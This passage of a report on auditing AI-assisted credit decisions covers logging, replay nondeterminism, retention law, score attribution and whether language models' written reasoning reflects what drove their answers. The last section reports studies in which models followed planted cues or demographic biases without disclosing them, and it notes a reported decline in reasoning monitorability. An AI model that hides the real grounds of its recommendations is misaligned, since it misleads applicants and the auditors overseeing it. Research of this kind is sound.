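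A hash chain can reveal changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was true when it was written. Khatchadourian's logs had both problems. The test software had rewritten the logs of cases with changing decisions and left the tools' results blank, which a hash chain with an outside copy would have exposed. The software had also recorded a false temperature of zero, and a chain would have preserved that error without revealing it.

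A chain also can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a follow-up by Khatchadourian, therefore treats whether a record preserves what actually ran as a separate measurement. Banks could check for missing events by reconciling the log with an outside source, a method used in data-quality control. If the supplier bills for 10,400 model calls in a month and the log contains 10,150, someone should look for the other 250.

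### Why the same system may not give the same output

Replay means rerunning the same system on the recorded inputs to check whether it produces the same output. This usually works for a scoring model on the bank's own computers. It can fail for a language model, even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks the most probable token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, but if it starts with 10^20, subtracts 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The calculations behind the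 joinery's memo therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server was. Usually this doesn't change the text, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text then builds on that word.

Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the best version of this fix, compared with 26 seconds normally. A bank that runs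 its own model could accept that delay for credit memos, but one that rents a model depends on its supplier to offer the fix.

Small differences in a memo's wording needn't matter to a borrower, but a changed recommendation would. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) ran language models repeatedly on 32 invented cases from lending, trading, money-laundering control and portfolio management, and compared only their verdicts. A rented Claude Haiku model at temperature zero departed from its usual verdict in one of 320 runs. Claude Opus 5, which no longer accepts a temperature setting, did so in one of 960 runs. It referred a loan it normally approved, citing a single missed payment. Han presents these results as proof that departures happen, not as estimates of how often. A small model on a local machine never departed from its usual verdict at temperature zero. With no temperature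 set, it gave its usual verdict in only 91% of runs, and a chain of ten agents built on the same model did so in 79%.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025), an earlier paper by Khatchadourian and a co-author, compared models on financial tasks over 480 runs. At temperature zero, two small models were consistent, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was not. The paper concludes that some models are unsuitable for regulated work whatever their settings. That looks too strong, because Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers from a model about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B after changing the software around it.

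An AI agent can reach the same decision through different steps. On the data-error task in *Replayable Financial Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. Some of these differences are harmless, such as two lookups in reverse order, but others could matter. In one case about a negative share price, the agent decided to quarantine the record all three times but called the tool for alerting a human only once. A bank that compared only the decisions would miss this difference.

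Results like these also depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. A supplier's claim of "95% consistency" means little unless the supplier also gives the number of runs.

### What changes after the decision

Han also ran the 32 cases on four Claude Opus releases spanning 185 days. The second release gave the same usual verdicts as the first, but the match fell to 29 of 32 with later releases. Every changed verdict was more cautious, and the cases that changed with the third release differed from those that changed with the fourth. These were dated releases that a customer could see. A supplier can also change a model behind an unchanged name, which would be harder to notice, or retire the model. The bank's contract determines how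 much warning it gets.

The bank's own changes can also break a replay. If it adds a new lending policy to the collection that the memo tool searches, the same search may return different passages. Khatchadourian therefore distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent consults today's sources, from a controlled replay, which uses stored responses. A controlled replay can still fail if the agent takes different steps and requests something the bank never saved.

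Even a simple scoring model can fail to reproduce an old decision after an update. Han trained one version of a model on 5,808 credit records and a second on 7,745, using the same code and the same five variables, then tested both on 1,937 other applications. The two versions were almost equally accurate, but 23 decisions changed. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just below the limit of 0.55, so a refusal became a referral. All 23 scores had started close to a limit. Rerunning the old version restored the original refusal. Banks can easily keep and rerun old versions of models they own, because a scoring model of this kind takes up very little storage space.

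### Replaying an output and reconstructing a decision

Reconstructing a decision means using stored evidence to show what the model produced, what the officer saw and what the bank then did. It doesn't require the model to produce the same memo again. If the bank has the original memo and can show that nobody changed it, getting a different memo from a rerun doesn't change what the officer read.

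*Reliable Before Profitable* applied this principle in its replays. It reran the fixed calculations but used the language model's stored proposal, and still recovered every decision.

Han sets a stricter standard, arguing that a bank can defend giving authority to an AI system only while it keeps enough evidence to explain and materially reconstruct how the system used that authority. Human loan officers would also fail this standard if it required repeating every output exactly, because an officer can't decide the same case afresh. But a bank can question an officer about the case. To find out whether the language model would have recommended approval with a profit of 62,000 euros, the bank has to run the model again, and a newer version could answer differently.

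Replay is still useful for testing what would have changed an output. Han reran the preserved scoring model for the refused applicant, changing one input at a time. Each of three changes turned the refusal into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. With a rented language model, a bank may have only a few months to run such tests. It could run them on a sample of refusals soon after the decisions and store the results, without waiting for a complaint.

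An exact replay also doesn't show that a decision was sound. Han ran a small language model at temperature zero on 32 real credit applications, and the model produced identical records every time. It approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the earlier scoring model had refused.

### How long to keep the record, and how much of it

The EU AI Act requires automatic event logging in high-risk systems, which include those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. It does not list in detail what credit systems must record. Once these duties apply, Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Banks must keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires, which can mean keeping them for longer. A system that assesses the joinery's loan would probably count as high-risk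 if the owner is a sole trader, but probably not if the joinery is a company.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep credit applications and any recorded information they used to evaluate them. Lenders must keep these records for 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision, or 12 months for most small businesses. For businesses with revenue above one million dollars, the period is 60 days, unless the applicant asks in writing for the reasons for the decision or for the lender to keep the records. An AI memo that an officer used would probably count as recorded information. It is less clear whether the model's version or instructions would.

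These are minimum periods, and a dispute can begin after they end. Under the same US act, an applicant has five years to sue for discrimination. A lender that deletes everything after 12 months could face a claim in the fourth year with no record of how it reached the decision.

One can object that fuller records accumulate personal data. The joinery file may contain the owner's bank statements, a guarantor's address and employees' wages, and a full log creates a second copy of all of this. The log also records how many minutes each officer spends reading. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs shouldn't be used to justify surveillance of workers or users.

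The bank can limit access by letting investigators open a full record only for a stated reason and logging each time they do. It can also store the documents in a separate, better-protected system and put only their hashes in the hash chain, so that deleting the text later leaves the chain intact. A hash of a short item, such as a date of birth, gives little protection by itself, because anyone can hash every possible date and look for the match.

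Redaction is harder because it can remove evidence an auditor needs. Ojewale and colleagues advise banks to prefer metadata, such as times and version numbers, over raw text. In the joinery case, metadata would show that the model called the calculator but not that it used the wrong profit figure. An auditor would need the note on the workshop move but not the guarantor's address, so the bank could remove the address.

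A bank can also vary the amount of detail by risk tier, which it assigns to each AI use based on the consequences of failure. It might keep the full record for a loan refusal or a blocked account, and only metadata for a chatbot that tells customers when branches open. The FINOS draft applies to information at all four of its sensitivity levels, but it gives a bank enough discretion over the detail and duration of records to set tiers.

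Nian and colleagues say their work doesn't establish which privacy measures leave enough detail for an audit. A bank could test this on its own files by giving a sample of redacted records to someone who didn't work on the cases and asking that person to reconstruct the decisions. The bank could then restore the fields that turn out to be necessary.

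## Reasons drawn from credit-scoring models

A bank that has kept a scoring model and its inputs can rerun the model and get the same score, but a refused applicant will want to know what lowered the score. Lenders usually answer with attribution, a calculation that divides a model's score among its input variables. The arithmetic is exact, but the bank has to choose whom to compare the applicant with and how to treat overlapping variables, and a different choice can produce a different main reason.

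### Dividing a score among its inputs

Suppose the joinery's owner also applies for a personal credit card, and the bank's scorecard uses only two variables. It deducts 40 points per unit of credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) and adds four points for each year of credit history. The owner has a utilisation of 0.70 and three years of history.

In a linear model like this one, every variable has a fixed weight, and its contribution is

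contribution_i = weight_i × (applicant's value − reference average)

The reference is the group with which the bank compares the applicant.

| Reference group | Average utilisation and history | Contribution of utilisation | Contribution of history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.50 and 6 years | −40 × (0.70 − 0.50) = −8 | 4 × (3 − 6) = −12 | Short history |
| Approved applicants | 0.20 and 7 years | −40 × (0.70 − 0.20) = −20 | 4 × (3 − 7) = −16 | High utilisation |

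The owner scores 20 points below the average applicant and 36 points below the average approved applicant, and the contributions in each row add up to the corresponding gap. The main reason differs between the rows, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

In most newer models, the effect of one variable depends on the others, so there is no fixed weight to multiply. Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of sharing a joint gain among players in a game, deal with this. The calculation starts from the reference values and switches the variables to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each switch. A variable's Shapley value is its average movement over every possible order of switching:

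φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of variables, and v(S) is the score when the variables in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out variable i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. In a linear model the order makes no difference, so the formula reduces to the simple one above.

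Shapley values can hide an important reason because they average over the orders in which factors are added. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in log odds, a scale on which credit models add up risk. A short history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the credit file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

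### How much the comparison group matters

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit-bureau records to measure how the choice of comparison group affects explanations of refusals. They had written the formula that determined who defaulted, so they could also check the model against it. In each of five runs, they trained a model built from decision trees and explained 400 refusals, comparing each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. They chose those 50 either at random or for their similarity to the refused applicant.

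Comparing refused applicants with similar applicants instead of random ones changed the main reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true formula, while keeping the same comparison applicants, changed it for only about 7%. On these data, the choice of comparison group changed the main reason far more often than the model's errors did.

One refused applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. Compared with the random group, missed payments contributed 1.87 to a total gap of 1.76 (favourable variables offset some of the 1.87), and use of credit contributed almost nothing. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, but on average they used only 27% of their credit. Compared with this group, use of credit became the main reason at 1.14, and missed payments fell to 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked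 this case because the change was so large. Real lending data could give a figure well above or below 32%.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), from the US bank Wells Fargo, illustrates its method with a more distant reference, a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every variable. In one refusal, the age of the applicant's credit accounted for about 59% of the gap and recent inquiries for about 31%. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the pass mark suits a refusal better because it shows where the application fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo method also allows a reference of that kind.

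### Variables that overlap

Credit variables often contain overlapping information. Suppose a file has two identical flags for a missed payment, and the model uses only the first. A method that replaces missing values with those of a reference applicant attributes the whole effect to the first flag. A method that estimates missing values from the remaining variables attributes half the effect to each flag, because each can be inferred from the other. With the second method, the bank could give a customer a reason based on the flag that the model never used. Splitting the effect could also rank missed payments below other reasons and leave them off a short list.

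The first method has a different weakness. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three values creates a record that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore switch all three together, but the result doesn't show whether the bank should tell the applicant about a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation.

### When tests of an explanation disagree

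Banks can choose among several methods of explanation, including SHAP and LIME. SHAP is a widely used family of Shapley calculations. LIME makes small changes to the applicant's data, reruns the model each time and fits a simpler model to the results. In *Managing explanations*, a Financial Stability Institute paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that such explanations may not match what the model did, and that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. They add that no measure of an explanation's correctness is universally accepted.

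The tests can give different results. Suppose a model deducts 30 points if an applicant has a missed payment, a court judgment or both, and five points for recent inquiries. An applicant has all three. One notice lists only the missed payment, and another lists only the inquiries.

A sufficiency test keeps the listed factor, removes the others and checks how much of the 35-point deduction remains. The missed payment alone accounts for 30 points and the inquiries alone for five, so the first notice scores higher. A comprehensiveness test removes only the listed factor and checks how much of the deduction disappears. Removing the missed payment changes nothing, because the judgment still triggers the 30 points, while removing the inquiries gives the applicant five points back, so the second notice scores higher on this test.

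Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that checks how well an attribution predicts changes in the score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They don't treat the disagreement as measurement error. A stated reason could mean that the factor was enough to produce the refusal or that the refusal depended on it, and the bank has to decide which it means before picking a test.

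Shanklin and colleagues also cite an earlier study of tools that produce reasons for refusals, which FinRegLab, a US research organisation, published in 2023 with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University. That study used yet another set of criteria to judge the reasons, so its results are hard to compare with those of newer work.

### What would have changed the score

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the result. Suppose the pass mark for the credit card is 12 points above the owner's score. Lowering utilisation from 0.70 to 0.40 adds 12 points, so the bank could write "approved if utilisation were below 0.4". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think these explanations may suit customers better than technical ones.

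A counterfactual needs no reference group, and it would have picked up the utilisation figure that Shapley values kept off the notice in Shanklin and colleagues' example. But a decision usually has several counterfactuals. Three more years of history would also give the owner 12 points, and so would another year and a half combined with a utilisation of 0.55. The usual rule is to report the smallest change, but there is no obvious way to decide whether a 0.30 change in utilisation is smaller than three more years of history. When the explanation is for a customer, the bank would probably do best to choose the counterfactual they can act on.

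The sentence about utilisation also does not guarantee that paying off debt will lead to approval. By the time the owner has paid some off, the bank may have updated the model, which Han found can change decisions close to a limit. Where an officer decides, as with the joinery's business loan, a better score may not lead to approval.

### What US lenders have to disclose

In the United States, a lender that refuses consumer credit has to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or disclose the right to obtain them. Under Regulation B, saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient. The document that informs the applicant is called an adverse action notice, and the standard phrases it uses for reasons are called reason codes.

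The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible, sets out the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

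It also says a lender may compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark, with all applicants, or by any method that gives substantially similar results to either. The owner's card has only two variables, so the notice would list both whichever comparison the lender used. If a model has 30 variables and the notice has room for four, the choice of comparison group can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

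Two CFPB circulars had dealt with these duties more directly. The first, from 2022, confirmed that the duties apply in full to complex algorithms. The second, from 2023, concerned the CFPB's sample forms and warned lenders against picking a listed reason that didn't fit the case. The CFPB has since withdrawn both. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page dates the first withdrawal to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second.

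In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the rule takes effect on 21 July 2026 and removes every reference to the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. The law firm thinks it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Consumer advocates are more critical, as the title of NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* suggests. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) also covers a separate rule on small-business lending. Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither the withdrawals nor the April rule changed the duty to give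 accurate reasons or the official commentary on it.

Small firms are entitled to somewhat less. If the joinery were American and had revenue of $1 million or less, the bank would have to tell it about the refusal within 30 days of a complete application, but could do so orally, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action Notice Requirements for Business Credit Applicants*. If a firm's revenue is above $1 million, the bank must give written reasons only if the firm asks for them in writing within 60 days, according to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Denying large commercial applicant*.

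The joinery's score fell in a range where the bank lets an officer decide. The CFPB commentary calls this a gray band, and requires the reasons to come from both the score and the factors the officer actually reviewed. It has no category for a memo from a language model. If the officer read only the memo, the factors reviewed are presumably those in it, and the bank would need to know whether those factors came from the joinery's file.

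### What the EU courts require

European law puts more weight on how automated the decision was. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a German credit bureau that supplied scores to lenders but didn't decide on the loans. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the 2023 ruling as holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

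This makes the score's influence on a decision a legal question. A lender may have an officer sign every refusal and still draw strongly on the score. A trial that withholds the score from some officers would be better evidence of its influence than the rate at which officers override it.

According to the CJEU's press release on Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the company behind the assessment failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it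 applied, but need not disclose the algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, the dispute goes to closed proceedings. The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

These GDPR rights belong to people, so the joinery's owner has them for the credit card, but the firm, if it is a company, does not have them for its loan. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on a high-risk system, such as one for consumer credit scoring. Once it applies to such systems, the organisation using the system will have to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right also covers decisions in which a person took part, so a bank that can't tell how a score affected the decision will find it hard to comply.

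### A lawful reason and an internal trace

A US bank could reject the owner's card application with a notice that lists "length of credit history" and "credit utilisation", and meet its duty to give reasons. An auditor with only that notice couldn't tell how much each factor counted, which applicants the bank used for comparison, which version of the model produced the score or how close the score was to the pass mark.

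This can mislead the bank as well. If it changes its reference group from all applicants to those who narrowly passed, far more notices could list utilisation first the following month. Someone who monitors only the notices may conclude that the model has changed, or that customers are deeper in debt, when neither has happened.

Shanklin and colleagues also cite a concern that a lender can use the ambiguity of such explanations to choose ones that are hard to contest. A bank can guard against this by committing to a method and reference group before it sees any results. It should also keep every variable's contribution, the reference values and the software version used in the decision record, because the four reasons on the notice are not enough to rebuild the calculation.

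Even a complete attribution explains only the score, so it would have explained the joinery's 6% default estimate without revealing the memo's mistake about the firm's profit.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can follow directly. If an explanation matched a complex model perfectly, she reasoned, it would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite her for the point that SHAP and LIME can misrepresent the models they explain. The readable alternatives Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list include decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable.

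Rudin also claims that the bank gives up little by switching, because simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data are a table of meaningful variables. Most credit scoring uses such tables. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, however, cite the EBA on a trade-off between performance and explainability, and suggest that authorities may have to accept, with safeguards, some less explainable models that perform better.

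In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, a young credit file lowered the risk at high utilisation, a pattern that a simple model can miss. The standard measure behind traditional scorecards, which gives each age category one value for everyone, gave the correct direction for its effect in only 28% of the cases where the age of the file mattered. But Sudjianto and Burakov built this pattern in on purpose, and the designer of a readable model could add a term for the combination of age and utilisation. A bank can test whether a complex model predicts better for its own portfolio by building both kinds and comparing their errors on later loans, and it should use the complex one only if it does.

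Readable models have limits too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once, so a tree with hundreds of branches is not readable in practice. A readable model also leaves open which applicants to compare with. The two-variable scorecard for the owner's card is about as simple as a model can be, but its main reason still changed with the reference group.

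Text is a bigger problem for Rudin's case, because the claim about accuracy concerns data in tables. A short list of weighted words would be unlikely to capture the meaning of a sentence like the note about the joinery's move. The bank could use a language model only to extract facts, such as a one-off cost of 48,000 euros, and pass them to a readable scorecard. A person could then check each figure against the accounts and follow the scorecard's arithmetic. This would work for facts the bank thought to ask for, but the loan officer would still have only the model's own written reasons to explain how it arrived at the rest of its memo.

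## Whether a language model's written reasoning shows what drove its answer

The joinery's memo recommends refusal because operating profit fell to 14,000 euros. The figure is correct, and a banker might well give the same reason. But the recommendation could have depended mainly on the firm's trade or a remark in a broker's email, even though the language model wrote about profit. Faithfulness is how closely a stated reason matches what drove the output. Researchers mostly test it by changing the input and checking whether the answer and the reasons change accordingly.

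### Three texts that pass for the model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out steps before they answer. They then continue from that text, so a repayment figure in the steps can affect the answer.

The bank may receive only a summary of this text, which the supplier produces using a model. The summary may omit a remark that took up one line of the full reasoning.

An officer can also ask the model afterwards why it recommended refusal. The reply can't have caused the recommendation, because it came later. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of its method resembled looking up an approximate sum in a table. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

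Any model will give a justification when asked, but access to its full reasoning varies. A bank can get the full reasoning from many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) names DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and the OLMo-Think family. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally supplied summaries of the reasoning for their closed models. What suppliers provide differs by model and changes over time, so a bank should check what it receives and label it correctly in the decision record.

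The memo is the model's answer. Its reasons may differ from those in the reasoning that came before it.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can't look up the true reason for an answer, so they plant one. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Then they count how often the text mentions the cue:

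disclosure rate = switched answers that mention the cue / all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. Barez and colleagues report that, in one version, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for the wrong answers.

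In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used six kinds of cue to test two models that, unlike those, were trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the cue about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed them in 69.7% of those cases. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

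Young's disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's. He suggests the gap may reflect more explicit cues in his study, changes to the model and differences in how the two studies judged disclosure. How disclosure is judged can make a large difference. When the cue was a professor's opinion, a method that began by searching for phrases such as "professor said" found disclosure in 97.3% of cases, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue found disclosure in 53.9%. A bank therefore has to decide in advance whether a passing mention counts as disclosure.

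A rougher keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but he had asked them to choose a single option, which may have left little room for reasons. Even so, a loan officer usually reads only the memo, so frequent disclosure in the reasoning would be of limited help.

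Where a cue appears can also affect whether a model's written reasoning discloses its influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about a person's preferences, such as their political views, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a tool. With identical wording, every model was less likely to state in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer when the cue came from the tool. The share of answers that followed the preference without any such statement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher.

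Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap for seven of them and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often used the user's message without disclosing it. These preferences concerned matters such as politics and ethics, so the figures may not apply to lending. But a memo tool also gets much of its material from retrieved documents, so a bank should put its test cue where a real one would appear, such as in those documents.

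According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), the model's monitorability (how well its reasoning lets a monitor detect misbehaviour) is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### A broker's remark in 200 loan files

Suppose the bank runs 200 old loan files through its memo tool twice, once unchanged and once with an added email in which the broker writes, "I doubt this one will work out." The email contains no facts about the firm. In 50 files, the recommendation changes from approval to refusal. Of those 50 refusal memos, 12 mention the broker's doubt, so the disclosure rate is 24%. The other 38 cite only other reasons, such as thin margins.

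With 50 changed recommendations, the true disclosure rate could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. Some recommendations may also have changed by chance, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same file. The bank can check this by running the original files again without the remark. If ten approvals became refusals in that rerun, about ten of the 50 changes might have happened without the remark, and those memos would have had no influence to disclose. The disclosure rate for the other 40 could then be as high as 30%.

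The 24% excludes the remaining 150 files. Suppose the tool had recommended refusal for 80 of them from the start. A discouraging remark couldn't change those recommendations to refusal, although an encouraging one might have changed some to approval. For the other 70, the tool recommended approval both times, but the remark may still have made some of the memos more hesitant or brought the model close to recommending refusal.

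The test therefore shows only that the remark didn't change the recommendation in those 150 files on that run. The remark may still have had some effect on them, and the reasons in their memos may not be faithful. If 30 of the 150 memos mention the broker, those mentions don't count as disclosure, because the test found no change in the recommendations. The bank could repeat the test with an encouraging remark. It could also ask the tool for a risk grade as well as a verdict, to detect smaller effects.

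The disclosure rate also doesn't measure how often the remark changes a recommendation. Here, 38 of 200 files (19%) have a changed recommendation but no mention of the remark in the memo. Another tool might change only four recommendations and never mention the remark. Its disclosure rate would be zero, but it would be safer on this test because only 2% of files would have an undisclosed change.

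Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a similar test on lending with seven models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and looked at the pairs in which the model approved one version and rejected the other. They reported an attribute if the model favored one version significantly more often in these pairs and its reasoning cited the attribute as a reason for its decision in no more than 30% of them.

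Five models favoured female applicants by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and three favoured applicants with better English by up to 4.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, so someone who read only one of the responses would see an ordinary credit argument.

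Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method by planting preferences in a model's instructions. It detected 34 of the 40 that the model was told to hide, and correctly left out all 40 that the model stated openly. The main weakness is that a language model wrote the paired applications and may have changed more than the intended attribute. The models tested are older than those now on sale, and the method can find only attributes that a person or a model has proposed testing.

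### What the file supports and what drove the recommendation

A memo can pass every fact check and still give the wrong reason for the model's answer. The table shows four invented examples of what tests on the joinery's file could find.

| Factor | Does the file support it? | Did it drive the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| The memo cites a profit of 14,000 euros | Yes, it is in the accounts | Yes; with 62,000 euros, the model recommends approval |
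| The memo cites a slowdown in the building trade | Yes, it is in a sector report | No; without the report, the model still recommends refusal |
| The memo cites two missed card payments | No, the credit report shows none | Yes; when the bank adds a note saying so, the model recommends approval |
| The memo doesn't mention the broker's doubt | The email is in the file | Yes; without the email, the model recommends approval |

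Comparing the memo with the file would expose only the missed payments. To find out what drove the recommendation, the bank has to change the file and run the model again.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that attempts both kinds of check on money-laundering alerts. The system recommends whether to dismiss each alert, monitor the customer or escalate the case to an investigator.

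Suppose a florist deposits 9,500 euros in cash four times in a week, each just below a 10,000-euro reporting limit. The system first retrieves a small set of evidence, including the alert, the transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's policy on split deposits and similar past cases. It filters this evidence by customer, date and access rights, then ranks it by relevance. Every item gets a fixed identifier.

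The language model must then cite these identifiers in its recommendation, at least once in every paragraph, and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. For the florist, the list might include a busy week before Mother's Day. A program checks that each cited item exists and that amounts and dates match the evidence. If the memo gives total deposits of 39,000 euros instead of 38,000, the program returns it to the model and describes the error.

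The system then runs counterfactual checks, in which it might reduce each deposit to 3,000 euros, or remove the deposits from the bundle, and run the model again. If the model still recommends escalation for the same stated reason, that reason is suspect. If it still recommends escalation but the stated reason is now a transfer abroad, the deposits and the transfer may each have been enough to justify escalation.

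Torres and colleagues compare three versions of the system:

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With counterfactual checks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited evidence supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Appropriate response when a key item is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Numerical inconsistencies | 11% | 6% | 3% |
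| Invented policy claims | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that the system escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement in citations. The counterfactual checks add more on the removal test, which comes closest to measuring faithfulness. To pass this test, the model has to stop citing the missing item and adjust its recommendation or its rationale in the expected direction. A model could do that by rewriting its reasons while making the same recommendation, so the 76% result doesn't mean that the cited evidence drove 76% of recommendations.

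The paper also reports that, for 58% of alerts, the full system found a small change that would reverse the outcome. But a separate rules engine or scoring model determines whether the outcome has changed, so this figure partly describes that second system.

The results also call for caution because the alerts were synthetic, and the paper doesn't name the language models or include a review by experienced investigators. It describes using the citation checker on every version with a language model, which is hard to reconcile with 38% of the first version's citations being invalid. The system's design is more convincing than these results, and a bank could test it on its own past alerts. The bank would still need to find out whether investigators notice the unsupported claims that remain.

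### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

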